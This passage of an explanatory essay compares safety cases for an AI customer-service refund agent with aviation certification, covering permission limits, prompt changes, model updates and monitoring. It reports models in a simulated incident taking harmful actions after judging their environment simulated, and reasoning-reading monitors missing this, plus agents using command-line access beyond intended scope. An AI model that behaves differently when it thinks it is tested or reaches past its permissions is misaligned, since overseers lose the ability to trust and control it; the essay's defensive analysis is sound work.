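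The wider permission shows most clearly why a safety case is needed. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 refunds a month and 1% are wrong. With a limit of €50, the mistakes cost at most €500 a month. With a limit of €500, they could cost €5,000, even if the agent makes no more of them. A component test might find no difference. An existing fault now has a new consequence, as happened with the 737 MAX's sensor.

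The effects of rewording the prompt are the hardest to trace, even though it looks like the smallest change. A sentence added to make replies friendlier might also make the agent more likely to grant refunds. Given Rabanser and colleagues' results on rewording, the shop has good reason to repeat its full set of tests after such a change.

If a new prompt lowered the success rate from 90% to 85%, the shop would need about 680 independent runs with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It could probably do that overnight, using a copy of its database and a program to score the logs. To have the same chance of detecting such a drop, the landing aid's maker would have to fly about 680 approaches with each version. Limited reassessment is attractive mainly because tests are expensive, so the argument for it is weaker when a realistic copy of the system costs little to run.

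### Where the comparison with certified hardware fails

An aircraft maker decides when a new version of its network goes into service, but the shop may rent its model from another company. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider can update such a model without notice, so the owner of the surrounding system can't assume it is running the version it assessed. A contract can guarantee a fixed version for a period, but the shop will have to reassess its agent when that version is withdrawn.

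The operating domain is also harder to define. The landing aid's network works between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway, but the shop can't set numerical limits on what customers write. It can restrict the agent to certain tasks, though the model then has to recognise which emails belong to them and can get that wrong.

Hardware also uses only the connections its designers gave it. The runway network can report a false position, but it can't create another route to the flight controls, so engineers can safely leave the landing gear out of the analysis. But an agent with a command line may be able to install a program or open a new connection. A part of the shop's system therefore counts as unaffected only if the agent's login or the network blocks access to it, not if the prompt just tells the agent to leave it alone.

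Monitoring has a similar weakness. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors look for reckless behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tried them on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The landing aid's monitor compares two positions and rejects a 40-metre difference whatever the network outputs. A fixed limit on refunds would also be hard to bypass with a persuasive argument.

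OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration and says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Tests that worked for the last model may therefore miss what the next one can do.

Even a well-designed test may not show how an agent behaves in service. A radio receiver works the same way on a bench as in an aircraft, but a language model can detect signs that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true. In a real environment, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly called it simulated and gone ahead. The shop can learn more by giving its agent real work with little authority, such as drafting replies for staff to send,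 and recording how often staff have to correct it.
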